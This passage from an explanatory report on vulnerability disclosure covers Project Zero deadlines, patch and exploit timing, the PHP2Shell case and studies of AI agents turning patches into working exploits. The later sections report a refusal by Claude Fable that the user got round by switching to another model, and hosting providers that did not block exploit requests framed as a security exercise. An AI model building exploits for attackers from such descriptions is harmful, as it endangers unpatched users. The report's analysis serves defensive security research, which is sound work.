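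The table combines that record with the flaw-by-flaw lists in Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*, which covers 2026. The last row includes only flaws whose 90 days had run out by 3 November 2026.

| Flaws reported | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the 14 extra days | Later or still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
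| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 9 (24%) | 5 (13%) |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days hardly changed over the first decade. It was already 85% among the first 154 bugs that vendors fixed (Google, 2015). Average fix times did fall for a time. Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, reported that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those reported in 2021, but warned that the samples were small and that changes in the team's choice of targets could shift the averages as much as changes in vendors' behaviour. Under the same deadline, Linux developers averaged 25 days from 2019 to 2021, while Microsoft averaged 83. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow partly because it released updates only once a month.

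Vendors have missed more deadlines lately, but the last two rows cover few flaws and few products. Of the six unfixed flaws in the 2026 row, five were in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. The sixth, which was Samsung's to fix, was only two days overdue. Vendors also have more to fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says that with help from AI models, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. On 30 October 2026 alone, it sent Apple nine reports.

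The record shows how vendors act before a deadline, which Arora and colleagues could not measure. Even in the recent lists, vendors fixed 87% of the flaws before the 14 extra days ran out. In those cases, the prospect of publication could put pressure on the vendor while attackers still had no details to work from. Project Zero carries out the threat to keep it credible. By July 2025 it had published 95 flaws without a patch, out of 2,131, and had extended the deadline for only ten.

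But nobody knows how fast the same vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Schoen acknowledges that Project Zero's reports may get faster action than other people's because vendors trust the team's work and know it will publish. Project Zero also says that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Some of the faster fixes may therefore have delayed fixes for flaws that other people reported, and the overall danger to users may fall by less than the record suggests.

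### Shorter deadlines

Google's Project Zero changed its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on 13 November 2026. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Since 2021, it had normally waited 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. Users now have only the time left before the deadline to install a fix, which is 43 days if the vendor releases it on day 47, so vendors have more reason to finish early. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days.

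Silvanovich argues that AI has made attackers faster at finding flaws and at working out an exploit from a patch. It has also made rediscovery more likely, and in the Slotbook calculation the case for a deadline was strongest when rediscovery was likely. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (Shepherd, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider tightening of bug disclosure.

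Project Zero is phasing in the limits because vendors objected to an immediate cut. They feared that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still reorganising their work. They also warned that companies might fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more serious ones, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. The last outcome would be the worst for users, because the flaws would be published without being patched any sooner.

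The 2026 list suggests how much vendors would have to improve. Of the 46 flaws in the table's last row, they fixed 21 within 60 days, including 15 within 30. They had a 90-day limit, so they may have been able to work faster. A direct test of McQueen and colleagues' doubts about 60-day deadlines will begin in February 2027.

### From a written patch to a protected user

None of these studies measures when users became safe. Vendors can also take longer to release a patch than to write it. Schoen could measure these steps separately for three open-source browser projects. Chrome's developers took about 5 days to put a fix in their public code and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, which underlies Apple's Safari browser, the averages were 12 days and 61 days. Anyone reading WebKit's code could therefore study the typical fix for two months while users had no update to install. Pressure that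 only sped up the writing of fixes would barely shorten the total wait. If releases stayed on the same schedule, it would also lengthen the patch gap between a fix appearing in public code and its release.

The first patch may also fail. Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security patches were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. Among the incomplete patches they examined, the median wait for a further patch was about six months. Company staff had told Spafford that disclosure leads to less testing, but Li and Paxson did not compare hurried patches with unhurried ones, so their figures cannot settle whether that is true.

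Many products also contain other companies' code, so a phone maker, for example, has to pass on fixes that somebody else wrote. To speed this up, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Companies that depend on the product then know that a fix is due. Willis, the team's head, said a flaw is fixed for users only when they download and install the update, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

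Project Zero's lists now include the first date on which a user's device was known to have the fix. For one Samsung flaw, that date was three weeks after the official fix, but it is listed as "Unknown" for about four in five of the fixed flaws on the 2026 list. Publicity may not make companies install patches sooner, according to an analysis of 473 exploited flaws reported in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

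## What happens to attacks after exploit code is published

Until users install a patch, attackers can use whatever they learn about the flaw. The increase in attacks is hard to measure because security products usually detect an attack only after someone has identified the flaw behind it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), who both worked at the security company Symantec, addressed this problem in *Before We Knew It* by going back through old records from 11 million computers running the company's products.

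They started with publicly catalogued flaws and looked up which malicious programs Symantec had linked to each one. They then collected the fingerprints of every file Symantec's antivirus software had detected as one of those programs, and searched a separate history of downloads for when each file first appeared. If a file that exploited a flaw had reached somebody's computer before the flaw became public, they counted it as a case of zero-day exploitation.

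"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and most hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on each flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting it grew by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

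This is the jump in Schneier's curve, but it does not isolate the effect of publication. Once a vulnerability is disclosed, attackers who already knew about it no longer have a reason to use it sparingly, so some of the new attacks may have come from them. The largest multiples also start from a very low base, since a 100,000-fold rise can begin with a single computer. The method may exaggerate the rise too, because files that attackers stopped using before Symantec learned to detect them would not appear in the records, and most of those files would date from before disclosure.

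The multiples also include attacks on computers that already had the patch. If most clinics had updated Slotbook, a tenfold rise in attacks would do much less than ten times the harm.

### Full and limited disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that record intruders. Flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks on average than flaws that were still secret or unpatched. After adjusting for time, they found that a patch for an already known flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks that then faded. In the second case the patch also revealed the flaw, so disclosure helped attackers even when a fix was released at the same time.

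Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied companies that buy reports of flaws and pass them to the vendor. Using two years of security alerts, they compared flaws reported this way with other flaws. Attackers were less likely to exploit the purchased flaws, made fewer attempts against them, and spread those attempts less widely.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, made attacks spread faster and exposed more of the potential targets to them. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same either way.

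The same number of attacks can do more harm if they happen sooner. A thousand attempts to exploit a flaw in the first month will reach many unpatched computers, but if attackers spread those attempts over two years, most will fail wherever people install updates. Mitra and Ransbotham's result therefore suggests that publication does harm mainly by making attacks happen earlier.

### What Kenna and Cyentia found

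Those studies compared ways of disclosing a flaw, with or without a working exploit. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) looked specifically at exploit code. The Cyentia Institute wrote it with Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The report covered flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2020. It combined Kenna's records from nearly 500 organisations and their 13 million devices with attack data from the security firm Fortinet and others. The records included more than 6 billion instances of flaws, because the same flaw can exist on thousands of devices.

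When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Cyentia found no support for the argument that early release makes organisations patch faster and helps security firms detect attacks. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploits had come out early, compared with 53 days for other flaws. Detection signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, also arrived later. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations.

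Jay Jacobs, a partner at Cyentia, concluded that "publicly sharing exploit code benefits attackers more than defenders", according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

Of every 1,000 flaws in the study, 65 had exploit code, attackers had exploited 37, and 13 fell into both groups.

| | Attacked | No recorded attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
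| Exploit code published | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No published code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| All flaws | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

One in five flaws with published exploit code had recorded attacks, compared with about one in 39 of the rest, so attackers were roughly eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if code was public. The 15-fold figure instead compares the amount of attack activity among flaws that attackers had exploited at least once. The security reporter Uchill conflated the two measures by writing that flaws with exploit code "were exploited 15 times more often than those without".

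In the table, four-fifths of the flaws with published exploit code have no recorded attacks, and nearly two-thirds of the flaws that attackers did exploit had no published code. Published code is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, though it could still make one more likely.

### Whether the code causes the attacks

Part of the 15-fold difference would remain even if researchers stopped publishing exploits, because researchers and criminals are interested in the same flaws. Both will spend time on a flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular program from across the internet, but not on one that lets a logged-in user crash an obscure program. A comparison of averages cannot show how much of the difference would remain.

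Researchers sometimes write an exploit because they have already seen a flaw used in attacks and want to warn people or test a defence. Such a flaw counts as having both published code and heavy attack activity, although the attacks came first.

The 98-day figure has a similar problem. Exploit code tends to come out before a patch when something has gone wrong, such as a vendor ignoring the finder or taking unusually long over a difficult repair. Products from such vendors may also be easier targets. This could also explain the slower fixes, since a company might need ten more days for a product that is awkward to update, whether or not anyone had published an exploit.

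Publication may also make attacks easier to see. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), which announced the previous volume in the series, raised this possibility about its own result. Security firms can use published code to write detection signatures, so attacks may appear to start earlier only because firms have begun to detect them. The 2021 finding that signatures arrived later counts against this explanation for the 98 days. It gives less assurance that the amount of activity was measured accurately. A firm without an exploit to study may miss many attacks on a flaw, and a signature can also match a company testing its own systems with the published code.

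Kenna had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold a product that tracked published exploits and showed customers which flaws were urgent. But the product would be useful even if exploit code only predicted attacks and didn't cause them, and the evidence that it predicts them is good. Kenna's interest may therefore have influenced the choice of topic more than the direction of the result. Its customers were also unusual because they were paying for help in prioritizing exploited flaws. If even they did not fix flaws with early exploits any faster, ordinary companies seem unlikely to.

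The earlier volume covered 473 exploited flaws from 2019, and its estimate of the attackers' head start was 47 days, about half the later estimate. The later volume covered more years and more flaws, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but a head start measured in days will probably change with the sample. For about a third of the flaws, exploit code came out before the patch.

Security teams fixed flaws faster when the patch came out before the exploit code, even when the time was measured from the patch's release. But in either case, releasing a patch did not stop the attacks. Over the 15 months that Kenna and Cyentia studied, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine months, and defenders were ahead for six. Only 6% of the exploits were seen at more than one in a hundred organisations.

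### How fast organisations install patches

The harm from giving attackers a head start depends on how many computers would have been patched by the time attacks would otherwise have begun. Organisations in Cyentia's 2021 data fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP (whose programs run many large companies' accounts and supply chains).

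Withholding an exploit protects more users when a product is patched quickly. Suppose that a patch is available, that organisations install it at a steady rate, and that withholding the exploit makes attacks begin 98 days after the patch instead of on the same day. At the faster of those two speeds, with half of the remaining flaws fixed every 22 days, about 95% would be fixed before attacks began. At the slower speed, with half fixed every 900 days, only about 7% would be.

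The ten-day gap between 63 and 53 days is also small by comparison. The choice of product seems to affect the speed of installation far more than publicity does. Google and Microsoft deliver many of their updates automatically, so a busy administrator doesn't have to decide whether to install them. For Google and Microsoft products, defenders stayed ahead of attackers for all 24 months that Cyentia tracked, but for Siemens industrial equipment and the website software WordPress, they stayed ahead for only three. If Slotbook updated itself overnight, its maker could tolerate an early exploit much better than if each clinic had to call a technician.

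### When the first attack precedes the patch

Attackers may not need anything to be published before they exploit a flaw. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, calculates the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018 and -1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated it at -7 days for 2025. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, took this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

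A patch cannot cause an attack that happened a week earlier. If most serious attacks begin before the patch, withholding exploit code afterward cannot prevent the first attacks. A negative average time from patch to first attack also strengthens the case for telling users early, because secrecy keeps from victims information that attackers already have.

But the average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most flaws are exploited after the patch. If attackers exploit four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it, the average is -7 days. A few long-running secret campaigns can lower the average in this way even if nothing changes for the other flaws.

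Mandiant measures time to exploit from the patch's release, but a researcher may publish details or code before a patch exists. If someone posts an exploit on Monday, criminals use it on Tuesday and the vendor issues a patch the following week, the time to exploit is negative even though publication prompted the attack. Kenna and Cyentia found that code preceded the patch for about a third of exploited flaws, which suggests this could be common.

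Time to exploit also records only the first known attack, which usually comes from someone skilled or rich enough to obtain a secret flaw. It doesn't show how many others attack later. In July 2025, at least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents inside companies, before Microsoft released a patch, and three more began afterwards, as Help Net Security reported from Mandiant's findings. Several groups also attacked a flaw in SAP's software before the April 2025 patch, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups began attacking it afterwards.

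Bilge and Dumitras saw the same pattern on a larger scale, with few attacks before disclosure and many after it. The attackers who join late are the most likely to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", so they are the ones restraint in publishing might stop.

### The dates behind the averages

Measuring any of these intervals requires knowing when the first attack took place. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the source of each attack date in their open data on 3,758 exploited flaws. For 2,401 flaws, the recorded date was the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed them. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, nearly all from honeypots run by one organisation, Shadowserver.

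Catalogues often add flaws in batches, so a flaw's listing date can be much later than the first attack on it. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, but attackers had begun exploiting many of them years earlier. In all, 1,041 of the attack dates fell on days when a catalogue published or imported a backlog.

With those removed, the first recorded attack came after disclosure for 2,389 flaws, at a median of 298 days, and before disclosure for only 69. By this measure, fewer than 3% were zero-days. However, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount that the Mandiant analysts Charrier and Weiner classed 97 of 138 exploited flaws from 2023, or 70%, as zero-days. The average time to exploit in that sample was five days.

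The difference probably arises because Mandiant's analysts follow serious intrusions closely and try to establish when each began, while a catalogue's editors add old flaws whenever they learn of an attack. Charrier and Weiner still thought their figure was conservative, because companies rarely publish the date of the first attack, and may give only the month or quarter.

Late dates make publication appear more responsible for attacks than it is. If attackers began using a flaw in March, a researcher published an exploit in April and a catalogue listed the flaw in May, the data would wrongly show the attacks starting after publication. Other errors make attacks appear to start too early. One catalogue had filled in 375 of its listing dates with the exact time at which the flaw became public. Before Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed these, 157 flaws appeared to have been exploited before disclosure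 instead of 69, most of them by a fraction of a second.

Dates for published exploits are no more reliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued flaws, published a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 days after disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own median was 610 days, but they included only exploited flaws whose first recorded exploit came after disclosure. Their data covered only exploits in one large archive or certain chat channels, so they would miss earlier code published elsewhere.

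Cyentia used different records, and nobody has shown that they contain the same mistakes. But it compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out afterwards, and an error of a few weeks in either date can move a flaw from one group to the other. Such errors matter less to the claim that flaws with published code are attacked more widely, because that claim doesn't depend on exact dates.

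### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, people could watch these events almost hour by hour with two much-publicised flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports PHP's developers.

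Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws had been known privately since an outside audit raised it in 2024. Nobody knew then how to use it to run code, and the developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other people's software, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made their full impact clear. The security team made fixing them its top priority that day.

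The patch came 71 days later. The developers had released no patch in about two years after a private report with no deadline, which fits the economists' account of how a vendor behaves when left alone. But they stepped up their work before the public heard anything, because someone had shown them privately how serious the flaws were. Schneier had wanted such proof made public, but in this case showing it to the developers was enough.

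The argument from rediscovery also held, since OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws while auditing PHP. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company found the issue itself that night with an AI model and a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). By then, close to 100 vendors were preparing to release the fix together.

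Word of the flaws began to leak within days. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches, which would be 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Rumours reached social media on 19 October. Calif accidentally published a video that showed its exploit working and revealed further details. Calif deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the PHP Foundation said the video sped up other people's attempts to write exploits.

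On 20 October the PHP team announced that it would fix two critical flaws at 14:00 UTC the next day, a day earlier than planned. According to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, the team did not say what the flaws were and said it might release the fixes sooner if details leaked or attacks began. Supposed exploits spread online that evening, but the foundation examined several and found none that worked.

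At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard released packages containing the fix, more than six hours before anyone else. Lorenc said other security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild and that the rules allowed early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so Lorenc's standard would end every embargo early. The early release protected anyone who installed it, but it also gave attackers a fix to study while most users were still waiting for one. There is no sign that those six hours led to a successful attack.

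The official patches followed later that day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated, but many others could not update so easily. The security service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive updates. Cisco Talos, another security group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Greig, who reports both figures, notes that the addresses show where PHP is running, not how many systems are vulnerable.

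In the following days, up to the morning of 26 October, honeypots and network sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab recorded more than 50,000 attack attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that researcher Adel Karimi had deliberately configured to make the attack easy. These successes proved that attackers had a working exploit, but not that it would work on ordinary websites.

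Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation by that afternoon, and there was no mass exploitation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders got in.

Attack activity against PHP2Shell was very high by any count within a week, but there were still few known victims. This is a good reason to be careful with the 15-fold figure, because activity shows how much attackers want to exploit a flaw, and they may want to for weeks before they are able to.

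The most obvious explanation for the lack of victims is that the working exploits stayed private. The analyst Sanabria wrote at the time that all the public exploits seemed useless, and that Calif and Trail of Bits had working ones but had not released them. Trail of Bits' chief executive said its exploit was reliable against standard configurations. If so, the public had a notice and an explanation but lacked the tool that Arbaugh and colleagues associated with widespread attacks in the 1990s.

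Sanabria also credited luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit. The alarm may have helped too, by getting administrators the time and permission to patch quickly. One case can't show how much each of these mattered. Events went differently with a WordPress flaw three months earlier. Searchlight Cyber, the firm that found it, disclosed it on 17 July 2026, and other people posted exploit tools within hours, according to *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) by the security company Elastic. A researcher published the full method only after those tools were circulating. Scanning for vulnerable sites began immediately, and Elastic soon saw signs of the attack on its customers' machines. When a flaw is easy to exploit, a finder who withholds code may gain defenders very little time.

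Someone disclosed a related PHP flaw two days after the October patches, and users had to wait about four weeks, into November, for the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The new release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the PHP2Shell repair had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Users who had rushed to install the first patch were therefore still partly exposed.

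Later accounts disagree on how bad the attacks became. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the October flaws as "widely exploited" by 19 November. That could refer to widespread attempts, which the honeypots had already recorded, or to break-ins. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

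## What AI agents do with published hints, and what early access gives defenders

Chainguard found the PHP flaw with only a rumour and an AI model, and attackers can use the same help. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line and a web browser, so it can try something, check the result and try again. If an agent can turn a short notice about a flaw into a working exploit, an attacker with an agent no longer needs others to publish instructions or tools.

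In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much a published description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. They collected 15 publicly known flaws in open-source software, mostly web programs, and reproduced them on isolated machines. They connected the language model GPT-4 to a browser, a command line and a search engine, and gave it the public description of each flaw. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%).

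The descriptions seem to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without them, the agent identified the right weakness in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of those five. Many public descriptions contain no step-by-step instructions, so the agent had to work out the steps itself. Each try cost $3.52 and 40% of tries succeeded, which comes to $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25.

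GPT-4 was the only one of ten models that could exploit any of the flaws. The test may also overstate the value of the description alone, because the agent could search the web and may have relied partly on somebody's write-up or code.

### What a patch gives away

A patch can replace the description, because it shows what the programmers changed. Specialists have long worked backwards from patches to exploits, but it took them days or weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

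Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how much faster AI could turn security patches into exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) took 18 recent patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. They gave each model the changed code, a severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. They removed the programmers' own test for each bug, and cut off internet access so the models could not look up an existing exploit.

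The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. To show that it had found the right flaw, it first had to crash the old version of Firefox without crashing the new one. It did this for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes. It then wrote working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before users could install them, so an attacker working at that speed would have had more than two weeks to use the typical exploit.

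Microsoft doesn't publish the code of Windows, so an attacker has to compare compiled programs, which are much harder for people to read. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It crashed the unpatched system for 18 of them and gained full control of the machine for eight. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. All eight start from an ordinary user's account, so an attacker would first need some other way into the machine.

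Microsoft had rated 14 of these 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of the 14 and gained full control through one rated unlikely. A company that uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore leave itself open to attack.

Anthropic's public models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them at the time, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even though Xiao and colleagues had switched off its safeguards. But the public models were improving quickly. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could produce a crash from two of the 18 Firefox patches, and Opus 4.8, from May 2026, could do so from 11.

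The Firefox test used only the browser's code-running engine, without the other protections around it. Attackers also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues concluded that one person could turn a month of patches into exploits in "a single afternoon", but their Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and more than half of the patches in both tests produced none. In a larger benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157, or 17%, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

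Most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, so researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tried GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), they asked the model to attack the complete Firefox browser. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

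KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the model Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of each release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work alone. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones concerned security. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

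Every attack on the most recent versions relied on both a flaw that a patch had revealed and another that nobody had published. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Because the attacks shared this flaw, their success is weaker evidence about future versions than six independent successes would be.

The $1,000 also leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline copy of the environment. They also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser, but the model failed to break into it. Still, none of the companies that hosted the model for them blocked their requests, which they had presented as a security exercise.

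### Reports from the field

Programmers and security companies have begun to report attackers who move this fast. Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes publicly posting a fix in August for other programmers to review. The fix was for a flaw that could expose files a site's owner had not meant to publish. About ten minutes after the fix went up, Madhavapeddy's own web server began to receive requests that tried to exploit this kind of flaw.

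Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for fixes. That may be right, but scanners have sent similar requests to web servers for years. Without a count of how many usually arrive in ten minutes, nobody can rule out a coincidence.

Before the fix was public, Madhavapeddy told an AI agent roughly what kind of problem to look for. The agent found several related flaws, and it wrote an exploit in under a minute. Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes, in which insiders keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, no longer give defenders extra time. The PHP case supports only part of this argument, because finding the flaw from a rumour was much easier than writing a working exploit.

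Madhavapeddy also cites flaws in two programs for data and AI work, marimo and Langflow. Attackers first tried to exploit the marimo flaw nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. The first attempt on the Langflow flaw came after 20 hours.

*Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a tool built by attackers on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The tool watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the old code with the new, wrote an exploit for whatever the update had fixed and launched it. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) also reports that no human took part. The discovery shows that somebody has automated the whole sequence, but not how many attackers have done so or how often their exploits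 work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked at broader statistics and concluded in September that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

However, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Such an attribution would be hard to make, because attackers can run a downloaded model on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor them, and an exploit rarely shows which model wrote it. But if the model had quickly made large attacks easy for everyone, someone would probably have noticed the attacks, even without knowing their cause.

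### What withholding exploit code still achieves

Withholding exploit code gains users less time if an agent can write the exploit from the patch. The remaining protection depends on how many flaws agents can exploit and how quickly users update.

The table shows the average share of computers patched before attacks begin, again assuming that withholding the code delays attacks by 98 days, Cyentia's figure, or by only one day if an agent can exploit the flaw. Half of the remaining flaws are fixed every 22 days in fast products and every 900 days in slow ones.

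| Share of flaws an agent can exploit in a day | Patched in time, fast products | Patched in time, slow products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 7% |
| 17% | 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 59% | 4% |
| All | 3% | 0.1% |

Mythos Preview's success rate was 17% on the large benchmark and around 40% in Anthropic's two tests. At those rates, withholding code would protect most users of products that update quickly, because agents fail on most flaws. As agents improve, it would protect fewer of these users. Users of products that update slowly would lose little protection, since withholding code never gave many of them enough time to update.

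Publishing the exploit code would also bring less benefit than before. Defenders who could not write an exploit used to need a published one to test their systems. Now they could ask an agent to write one, though it may refuse. When Madhavapeddy asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to examine the faulty code, its safeguards blocked the request, and Madhavapeddy turned to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers can also switch models, so withholding the exploit code could hurt defenders more than attackers if defenders stay with a model that refuses.

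Vendors can still gain time by hiding the fix itself. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Google's Project Zero gave similar reasons for shortening its disclosure deadlines. Small open-source projects have a harder time keeping fixes private. Madhavapeddy had posted the fix openly so that more people would check it, and a library's maintainers don't control the computers it runs on.

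The Windows results show that hiding code offers limited protection, even for a large company. Once Microsoft ships a patch, anyone can compare the old and new programs to look for the flaw, so only quick installation protects users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for companies, typically takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. It doesn't force a restart, which some updates need, until day 11.

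### Giving defenders the model first

If agents can exploit flaws this quickly, defenders would do better to find them before attackers have such agents. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing for this purpose on 7 April 2026. The project's 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, received access to Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

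Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied the flaws that the 12 partners and IBM disclosed. Mosk compared the change at these 13 firms after the launch with the change at 267 Chinese firms over the same year, from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms were included because public AI models were also improving and helping everyone find more flaws, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined. If, for example, disclosures had tripled at the Glasswing firms and risen by half at the Chinese ones, Mosk would have attributed a doubling to early access.

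The Glasswing firms had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and access to the model added about 36 more, an estimated increase of about 120%. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a test can confirm, so the gains were not limited to the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

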